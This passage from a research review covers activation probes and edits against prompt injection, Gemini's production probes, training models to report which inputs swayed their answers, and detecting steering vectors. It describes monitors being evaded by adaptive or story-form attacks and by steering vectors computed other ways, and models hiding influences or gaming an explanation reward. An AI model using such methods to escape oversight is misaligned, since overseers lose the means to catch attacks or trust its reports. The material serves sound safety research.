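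They also tested whether edits could stop attacks on AgentDojo. For this they estimated a new direction from the difference between runs where an attack had succeeded and runs where the agent had resisted. When an activation lay further along that direction than is normal for harmless prompts, they pushed it back:

h ← h − λ × max(0, h·d − μ_clean) × d

Here h is the activation vector, d is the direction, μ_clean is the average of h·d on harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the edit. On 96 Qwen runs, attacks succeeded 84.4% of the time without the edit. Editing the position just before the agent's next action cut this to 31.3%, and editing the injected text cut it to 28.1%. Editing a random position lowered it only to 83.3%.

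The benefit was narrow. A direction estimated from attacks through Slack, a messaging service, lowered the success rate of a separate set of Slack attacks from 34.6% to 21.2%. The original role direction had almost no effect on them, even though role can be read well. A direction that worked well on one set of tool outputs did little against attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory. On Llama, the edit did not usefully reduce the success rate of attackers who adapted to the defence (26.3% without it, 27.4% with it).

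In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts using activations from individual layers, but they do not take this as evidence that those layers cause the model to comply. When they skipped the layers with the strongest signal in a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, they blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. This is better evidence that the layers contribute to compliance, though skipping whole layers also removes much besides the jailbreak signal.

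### Monitors in production

Google DeepMind uses activation probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than inputs with outsized influence, but they show what it takes to run an activation monitor on real traffic.

Long prompts were the largest problem, because a simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, which hides a short harmful passage. Averaging perplexity hides it in the same way. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares this probe with two older designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

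| Classifier | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest window (selected) | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
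| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The older probes missed nearly all attacks in long prompts, many of which had hundreds of thousands of tokens. The new one missed 3%, although its training examples were all short. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The new probe still missed 42.5% of attacks rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

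Because real attacks are rare in production, even a probe with a high AUROC can raise far more false alarms than real ones. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, then out of a million requests the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing the threshold.

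In a combined classifier, the probe classifies the clear cases alone and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as sending everything to Flash.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a good offline score does not show that an alarm will be useful. It cites evidence that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 can lower an agent's success rate once its warnings trigger interventions. It also mentions that a monitor can become outdated when developers update the model, since a probe reads the activations of one version.

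In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on work that can help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

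*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. An operator could use the tool to get a description of an assistant's activations as it reaches the forwarding line in an email. But training does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

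## Training models to report which inputs changed their answers

Developers could have a model report what influenced its answer, instead of using an outside tool to read its activations. An assistant might end its reply with a line naming any supplied information that changed its answer. Models can already write such lines, but the lines may be false. Researchers can check them by rerunning the model without the information to see whether the answer changes, and can use the results as training labels.

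### What models report without training

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which Li and colleagues cite, found that this reasoning often omits a hint that determined the answer. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it multiple-choice questions with cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a cue changed the answer, the model mentioned the cue only 8% of the time.

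In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions. They asked each question once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. They instructed the models to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON", naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, the level expected from guessing, to 0.66.

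GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 often named the suggestion, including in many cases where it had made no difference. The other nine models named it in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. The rate was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A wrong suggestion changed these models' answers in 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions, depending on the model, and in 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. A user would see few such answers, but would usually get no warning about them. The models almost always wrote the required line, so failure to follow the format doesn't explain the omissions. When the line named nothing, the rest of the reply disclosed the influence in at most 3% of the cases that Zhou and colleagues checked.

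A model that accurately reports one kind of influence may still omit another. Zhou and colleagues put an answer key in the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the key in 92% of the cases where the key had changed its answer, and never when it had not. It named influential user suggestions only 8% of the time.

### Predicting what happens without a hint

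Li and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and MIT, trained models to predict how removing a hint would change an answer. They took multiple-choice questions, added a hint pointing to one of the four options at random, and recorded the model's answers with and without the hint. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same questions and hints. After each one, they asked the copy whether the assistant's answer would change without the hint and which option the assistant would choose.

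The hints were worded so that removing one changed the model's answer in roughly half the cases. Qwen followed a plain hint often enough to reach this rate. For Llama, the hint was described as the answer to a previous, unrelated question.

After training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right in 83.4% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, got both right in 58.1%. The table also shows the results when Llama was the model being explained. The last two columns give an F1 score for predicting whether the answer would change at all, which counts both missed changes and wrongly predicted ones. A perfect score is 100.

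| Model whose answers were predicted | Both parts right, trained on itself | Both parts right, other model | Change or no change, trained on itself | Change or no change, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 74.2 | 71.3 |

Untrained Qwen's reported score of 8.9% looks too low. Li and colleagues also report that it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time and named the right option in 96.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. If those cases made up about half the test, Qwen should have got both parts right in nearly 40% of all cases. The comparison between the two trained models doesn't depend on this score.

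Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs doesn't have. The reverse test strengthens their case because Llama also predicted its own answers better than Qwen did, which would be unexpected if Qwen were simply better at this kind of task.

But a model can have this advantage without observing how the hint affected it. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer, while Llama has to guess which questions Qwen gets wrong. This advantage is useful, but it comes from having nearly the same weights. Llama's advantage in predicting itself was only about three points on whether the hint changed the answer, which is the question that matters most for a warning.

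Another of their experiments also gives reason for caution. They replaced some of a model's activations with activations from a different sentence, and trained models to predict the effect on the output. Qwen correctly predicted the effect on itself in 64.0% of cases, and Llama correctly predicted the effect on Qwen in 54.1%. When they trained Qwen without showing it the replacement activations, it still scored 59.9%, so most of its success came from the text and the description of the experiment.

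In the other, models learned to describe what particular directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, described them as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, so whatever access is involved can be shared by a closely related model.

The trained copy also explains the original model's behaviour, which may differ from the copy's own after fine-tuning. The question always identifies the hint, but an assistant reading an email would first have to work out which line to ask about.

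### Training the final line

Zhou and colleagues trained models to report influence as part of an ordinary reply. Their method, CREDIT (Counterfactual Relabeling for Dependence on Information Training), has four steps:

1. **Generate.** The model receives a question with a piece of information that points to a particular answer. It writes its reasoning, an answer and a "RELIED ON" line.
2. **Measure.** The researchers label the information influential or non-influential from four counterfactual answers, and drop the undecided cases.
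3. **Relabel.** They replace only the "RELIED ON" line. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise the line reads "none". The reasoning and answer stay as they were, even if the answer is wrong.
4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains once through the relabelled examples.

The 27,498 examples for Qwen3-8B covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The labels required no human annotation, and the same four counterfactual answers to a question were reused for every kind of information attached to it.

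Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Two further training runs reached 0.87 and 0.90. The table compares CREDIT with other ways of getting accurate reports from the same model.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Prompt asks for information only if the answer would change without it | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
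| Training to acknowledge influence in the reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT with the target lines shuffled between examples | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The most informative control is the shuffled version, which taught the model the same format but broke the link between each line and the example it described. The model then did no better than guessing, so the gain must come from labels that match their examples. A more detailed prompt raised Qwen3-8B only to 0.56, and it led Qwen3-14B to name the suggestion in 46% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

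Labels based on one counterfactual answer instead of four gave a score of 0.83, so the method still works with fairly noisy labels. Training on only the answer and the line gave 0.88, slightly better than training on the whole reply. But when Zhou and colleagues trained on the line alone, the model usually stopped writing its answer.

CREDIT also improved three other models. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and the scores of two DeepSeek reasoning models rose from about 0.6 to 0.87 and 0.85. These scores come from a test of only 105 questions. On the 1,708 questions used for the frontier models, the four trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the best frontier model.

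That comparison slightly favors the small models, which adopt suggestions much more often, so their mix of cases is different. On misconception questions alone, which CREDIT never trains on, three of the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.77, and no frontier model scored above 0.62.

The training changed what the Qwen models reported but had little effect on their answers. A wrong suggestion turned 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers into wrong ones before training and 18% afterwards. The labels also don't indicate whether an influence was warranted, so another method would be needed to determine which reported influences were excessive.

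### When the answer agrees with the suggestion

Naming the user's suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and writing "none" otherwise, is an easy way to do well on this test. This rule requires no knowledge of what influenced the model, yet it scored between 0.76 and 0.89 across the Qwen models and the first DeepSeek model. It works because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the user has nearly always taken it from the user.

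Users learn from the rule only what they can already see, not whether the assistant would have given the same answer without their suggestion. Zhou and colleagues therefore scored the models again using only the answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule is no better than chance.

| Model | 105 questions | 500 questions | 1,708 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
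| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 → 0.82 | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.58 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.69 |

The scores are lower than on the full test but well above chance. This is the best evidence that CREDIT teaches models something about dependence, because the model can't succeed by comparing its answer with the suggestion.

A model trained to report whether a user's input changed its answer could succeed by judging whether it already knew the answer. A model that is sure of the capital of France probably didn't need the user's help. To test this, Zhou and colleagues asked the untrained models whether they knew each answer, and treated a low probability of "yes" as a sign of influence. On the 500-question set, even with the cut-off that suited it best, this method scored 0.66 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.80 for CREDIT. On the smallest set, the two methods' scores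 were too close to tell which was better.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict influence from the question and the suggested answer, without access to the model. Adding the model's own "RELIED ON" line raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.87. So the line carried information that the classifier had not extracted from the text, but the classifier could predict much of the influence without it. They describe their result as accurate reporting and make no claim about introspection.

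Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses across six kinds of information, and annotators examined 100 of those errors. In 48 of 50 false attributions, the model would have given the same answer without the information. For example, without a suggestion, it answered 32 every time it was asked how many houses a game of Monopoly has. When a user suggested 32, it reported that it would not have given that answer without the suggestion.

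In most omissions, the model instead presented an answer taken from the input as its own knowledge. Without a suggestion, it answered all four times that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in *Dallas*. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, it agreed and wrote "none".

Both errors were more common when the model's own answer was unstable. The model wrongly credited the suggestion 16% of the time when all four counterfactual answers matched it, and 40% of the time when only three did. Some of these reports may be accurate for the particular reply, because a model that usually knows an answer can still defer to the user on one occasion.

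### Transfer to other kinds of information

An assistant will receive kinds of information that its developers left out of training. Zhou and colleagues tested three: a tag in the question's metadata labelled as a verified answer, a user's claim to be a professor in the field, and a note in the system prompt. The table shows Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy without training, after training on user suggestions alone, and after training on user suggestions and these three kinds.

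| Kind of information | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (never trained) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise (never trained) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| System-prompt note (never trained) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

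Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at reporting other inputs. It learned to name the user's suggestion or nothing, and on validation questions it wrote "none" in 63 of the 75 cases where a tool output had changed its answer. A developer who trained and tested a model only on user suggestions would see a large improvement and miss this problem.

Training on four kinds of input transferred to metadata and claimed expertise, but not to system-prompt notes. Zhou and colleagues tried rewording the note and adding system prompts to the list in the instruction, but neither helped much. When one neutral note stated a wrong answer, the trained model followed it almost every time and named it in 2% of the cases where it was influential. Training never included such notes, so it's unclear whether the gap comes from the lack of training examples or from a stronger tendency not to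 mention system prompts.

Changing the wording reduced the gains on the new kinds, from 0.24 to 0.04 for metadata and from 0.11 to 0.08 for claimed expertise. The metadata gain shrank because the untrained model did much better with the new wording, scoring 0.74. The trained model also scored slightly higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.75 on the original wording. The original metadata gain drops to 0.13 if the untrained model gets credit for copying the tag into its line.

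One test used passages that another research team had written to argue for wrong answers to science questions. Of the tests, it most closely resembles an assistant reading a document in its inbox. Untrained Qwen3-8B named the passage as an influence in 98% of the cases where it affected the answer and 65% of those where it did not. After training, the model named it in 86% to 92% of the cases where it affected the answer and 21% to 38% of the others, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

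Real inputs usually contain several pieces of information. When Zhou and colleagues supplied two pieces that pointed to different answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 500-question set from 0.64 to 0.75. Most remaining errors were omissions. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models named it only 8% or 9% of the time, even though their training had included that kind of information by itself.

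All of these experiments use questions with short answers, and every piece of information supports one of those answers. None tests whether a model can report what caused an action, such as a line in an email that made it forward the message. For short questions, rerunning the model without the suggestion is more accurate than a trained report. A single rerun reproduces the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this is slightly optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to make the label. A trained report is more useful when reruns take a lot of compute or when removing the information would disrupt the task, as it often would for an agent partway through a long job.

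### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

CREDIT shows the model the correct line. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) instead let the model write its own explanation and used *reinforcement learning* to reward explanations that were right about what influenced its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

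Each question had either a random word or a biased hint inserted into it. A random word might turn "The man walks over the steps" into "The man slowly walks over the steps". A hint told the model that a teacher, friend or colleague believed a wrong answer. Influence, I, was 1 if the insertion changed the model's decision and 0 if it did not. Mention, M, was 1 if the inserted word or hint appeared in the model's explanation and 0 if it did not. The reward was 1 when M equalled I and 0 otherwise.

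To score a whole set of explanations, they used the correlation between influence and mention. For two yes-or-no quantities this is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of influential insertions that the explanations mentioned, b the number of influential ones they left out, c the number of non-influential ones they mentioned, and d the number of non-influential ones they left out. If 50 insertions changed the decision and 50 did not, and the explanations mention 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, then φ is (1,600 − 100)/2,500, or 0.6. φ is 1 when the explanations mention every influential insertion and no others, and about 0 when what they mention is unrelated to influence.

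Half the training cases were influential. Without this balance, a model could get most of the reward by never mentioning any input. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they tried a similar reward on data where 79% of responses were non-influential, and their model stayed at 0.51 balanced accuracy. They also left out other parts of Cheah and colleagues' method, so their result is not a fair test of it.

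The table below gives the correlations for the two models, both with about 8 billion parameters. The last column covers question sets that Cheah and colleagues kept out of training.

| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biased hints | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
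| Qwen3-8B, biased hints | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Training clearly worked on familiar kinds of question. Only the results for Qwen with biased hints strongly support Cheah and colleagues' claim that training also generalised well to new kinds. For random words, the correlations on new questions were close to zero.

Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. The only clear case in the results table was Llama, where training on biased hints raised the correlation on random words to 0.18, while training on random words raised the correlation on biased hints to only 0.06. Cheah and colleagues report the transfer in the opposite direction, from random words to biased hints, and suggest that the model may have learned an abstract rule connecting influence with disclosure. They argue this because random words can't be learned as a fixed template, so the reversal removes most of the support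 for their suggestion.

#### Detection without disclosure

Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed its decision. Qwen learned this fairly well, and its answers reached a correlation with the truth of 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for biased hints.

The supervised-training scores for Llama are uncertain because two rows in the paper's table have probably been swapped. The table gives Llama 0.27 when trained and tested on biased hints, and 0.62 when trained on random words and tested on biased hints. A model is unlikely to do so much better after training on the wrong kind of insertion. The paper's text gives 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen on biased hints, but those are the reinforcement-learning scores.

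When asked to explain their decisions, the supervised models usually failed to mention the influences they had learned to detect. Some wrote that the inserted word had no effect. These omissions aren't very surprising, because the models had only practised answering a direct question. But they mean that a good score on direct questions doesn't show that a model will volunteer a warning.

Reinforcement learning led to more mentions of the inserted word, but an explanation can mention the word without disclosing its influence. In one example, inserting the odd adverb "tutorially" into one of three options for what a person giving directions would do next changed Llama's decision. After training, Llama wrote in its explanation that the person need not be organised in a "tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward because it contained the word, although a reader would not learn from it that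 the word had changed the answer.

The check can also make the opposite error and miss a paraphrase, because it looks for forms of the inserted word. Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the trained models were copying more of the prompt to get credit. The explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence.

#### Labels that go out of date

Cheah and colleagues measured influence once, on the original model, and used those labels throughout training, even though training changes the model. If a teacher's opinion made the original model switch its answer but stops doing so halfway through training, the reward still favours an explanation that mentions the teacher.

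This could also inflate the final scores, depending on which version's decisions the evaluation used, and the paper is inconsistent about that. The paper proposes measuring influence again at each training step, which would take more computation.

CREDIT also trains on labels from the original model, but Zhou and colleagues measured influence again on each trained model before scoring it. Wrong suggestions changed 51% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct answers before training and 40% afterwards, so some of the original labels would have been wrong for the trained model.

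### Supervising the reasoning or the answer

Other researchers have trained models to acknowledge influence in the chain of thought, where a monitor can read it. Turpin and colleagues call their method *verbalization fine-tuning*. They had Claude rewrite reasoning that hid a cue's influence so that it acknowledged the cue, and they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the results. They then trained the model with a reward for following misleading cues, and it followed almost all of them. On cues absent from the fine-tuning, however, 6% of its responses followed a cue without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model given the reward training without the fine-tuning.

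*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict what the first would have answered without a cue in its input. This raised a monitor's score by about 35 points, but the improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one.

Zhou and colleagues adapted verbalization fine-tuning to test whether acknowledgements of a suggestion's influence reach the user. They took CREDIT's examples and added a sentence to the reasoning acknowledging that the suggestion was shaping the answer. The trained model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final "RELIED ON" line scored 0.50.

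One possible explanation was that the training examples still ended with the model's original final lines, many of which read "none", so another training run excluded that line from the training objective. The model then acknowledged 77% of the 52 influential suggestions in the test in its reasoning, but still named none of them in its final line.

This result shows that a model can acknowledge an influence in one part of its output and deny it in another. It isn't evidence against the original method, which is meant to help monitors rather than users. The adapted version also used one stock sentence and left out the later reinforcement learning.

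CREDIT has a milder form of the same problem. Its models often draft a "RELIED ON" line in their reasoning, and after training the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of those responses, up from 2%. In one case, a metadata tag named Fidel Castro as the leader whom Ramon Mercader assassinated. The model answered Leon Trotsky all four times without the tag. With the tag, its reasoning named the tag as the source, but its reply answered Castro and listed "none" as what it had relied on. The reasoning was accurate here, so an operator who can read the reasoning should compare it with the reply.

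Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking to write a confession, a separate report produced after the task, and rewarded each confession only for honesty. Team members quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself and still keep whatever reward its bad behaviour earned. The model often confessed honestly when its main answer lied or hid a shortcoming, and training improved this modestly. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the confessions cover whether the model complied with OpenAI's safety policy. An assistant could therefore confess that it should not have forwarded an email, but fail to identify the line in its input that made it do so.

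## Training models to notice changes to their own activations

A model's report about how an email affected it is hard to check against what happened inside the model, because nobody knows exactly which activations the email changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a known vector to the activations, asking the model whether it notices anything, and comparing its answer with what they did.

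### Concept injection

The added vector is a *steering vector*, which pushes a model towards a concept or behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used such vectors to test Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference roughly represents the concept of bread.
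2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at one layer while the model reads the question and replies. On other trials, add nothing.
4. Count hits and false alarms.

A reply counted as a hit only if it was coherent, answered yes before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The yes had to come first because a model that the vector had pushed into writing about bread could otherwise infer from its own words that something was wrong.

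Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025 and one of the two best models in the test, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. The public Claude models raised essentially no false alarms. The model usually said it noticed nothing when the vector was too weak, while a vector that was too strong made the concept dominate the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" described seeing a speck of dust.

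Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes a model more likely to answer yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model detected random vectors only when they were about four times as strong as concept vectors, and even then only 9 in 100 of them.

The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. An assistant that is supposed to volunteer warnings would usually not be given such an explanation.

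In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. This suggests that Claude checks its earlier activations when judging whether it intended a word, and that someone who can alter those activations can also change what Claude says it intended.

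### Replication on an open model

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected the vector only while the model processed an earlier exchange with a fixed reply, then removed it before asking the question. The model could therefore answer correctly only by using traces of the injection in its stored activations.

With a plain description of the experiment, the average probability that the model's next word would be "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how earlier activations can affect later processing and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised these probabilities to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

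The effect depended heavily on the prompt, in ways that are hard to predict. The best of 24 combinations reached 84% balanced accuracy. It paired a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" with meaningless filler text around the question. On Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to earlier layers to show which words are most likely at each layer. With an injection and the helpful document, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. So a model can have information about an injection that doesn't appear in its reply, much as some models internally recognise a prompt injection without mentioning it.

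### Training detection

These experiments used models without special training. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report injections. This matters partly because safety researchers use steering vectors to test models and usually assume the model cannot detect them.

The training vectors represented 500 concepts at six strengths. Rivera and Africa computed them much as Lindsey did and added them at the last position of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The training mix had four parts:

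- In 50% of examples, they injected a concept and the model learned to report and name it.
- In 25%, they injected one concept while the prompt suggested another.
- In 12.5%, they injected random noise of the same length as a concept vector, and the model learned to report nothing.
- In 12.5%, they injected nothing.

The training data also included an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve the models' general abilities. The table shows results on 121 concepts not used in training.

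| Model | Injections detected, before training | Injections detected, after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

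None of the trained models raised a false alarm in 125 trials with nothing injected, but that is too few trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. In a separate test of injection positions, Gemma raised false alarms 5% of the time at the position used in the main experiment, so the absence of false alarms in the first test may depend on details of the set-up.

Text in the prompt could also interfere with detection. Gemma still identified the injected concept 89% of the time when the prompt falsely named another one, but 70% of the time when the prompt described Gemma as an assistant discussing another topic.

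### Why strength and direction matter

Rivera and Africa used a standard statistical model to predict when an injection should be detectable. It assumes that normal activations vary around a mean in a bell-shaped pattern. The detectability of a vector v added at strength α is then

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

SNR is the *signal-to-noise ratio*, and Σ is again the covariance matrix of normal activations. The square root is the length of v on the Mahalanobis scale, so a vector is easier to detect if it points in a direction where activations normally vary little.

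Under this model, the detection rate should rise steeply with injection strength. If the detector's threshold allows 1% false alarms, an SNR of 1 gives a detection rate of about 9%, an SNR of 2 gives 37%, and an SNR of 4 gives 95%. Gemma showed a similar jump, detecting no injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

The best possible detector for a known vector computes

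s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the observed activation and μ is the normal activation for that prompt. The score measures how far the activation has moved along v, adjusted for normal variation. A detector built this way for one direction can completely miss an equally large change in another.

The trained Gemma model had this weakness. Rivera and Africa used other methods to compute new concept vectors and scaled them to the usual length. The table compares detection with the new vectors' *cosine similarity* to the original kind of vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

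| Method of computing the vector | Cosine similarity to training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (used in training) | 1.000 | 89% |
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.937 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.287 | 1% |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 0.287 | 3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 0.241 | 9% |

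Gemma also failed to report random directions, but this was intended, because it had been trained to ignore noise. Its failures on PCA, ICA and LDA vectors are more worrying because these methods are also meant to capture the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues computed their vectors with a form of PCA and confirmed that they steer a Qwen model. Someone might therefore be able to steer a trained model without it noticing just by computing the vector differently.

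### Rotation towards a shared direction

To find out how a trained model turns an injected vector into a report, Rivera and Africa compared Gemma's activations with and without the injection at each layer after the injection. The difference at each layer is the *perturbation*. They averaged the final-layer perturbations over many training concepts to get a *detection direction*.

For concepts outside the training set, the perturbation's cosine similarity to the detection direction was about 0.2 at layer 28, where the vector was injected, and rose steadily to about 0.75 at layer 41, the last layer. Perturbations for different concepts therefore start in different directions and gradually rotate towards a shared one, which the model turns into a report. Disabling the five most important attention heads in any layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%, so detection does not depend on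 a small group of heads.

The simple formula Av + b, where v is the injected vector, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector, predicted much of the rotation. On new concepts, its predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual final perturbation, compared with 0.44 for a formula that could only stretch or shrink v.

Rivera and Africa then added the predicted perturbation at the last layer, skipping the layers in between. A measure of the model's tendency to report an injection reached 0.503, compared with 0.502 under ordinary steering and 0.348 without injection. Adding the original vector at the last layer gave only 0.326. This is good evidence that the rotated perturbation causes the report.

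A similar formula also worked on the model before fine-tuning, but the perturbation it predicted did not trigger reports in the trained model. Training seems to have redirected an existing process rather than built a new one.

### Detection without resistance

One might expect a model that can detect steering to resist it. Rivera and Africa tested this with 150 factual questions, using vectors that pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer. The table shows the share of trials in which the model gave that answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

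| Model | Before detection training | After detection training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% | 25.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% | 13.6 points |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% | 12.6 points |
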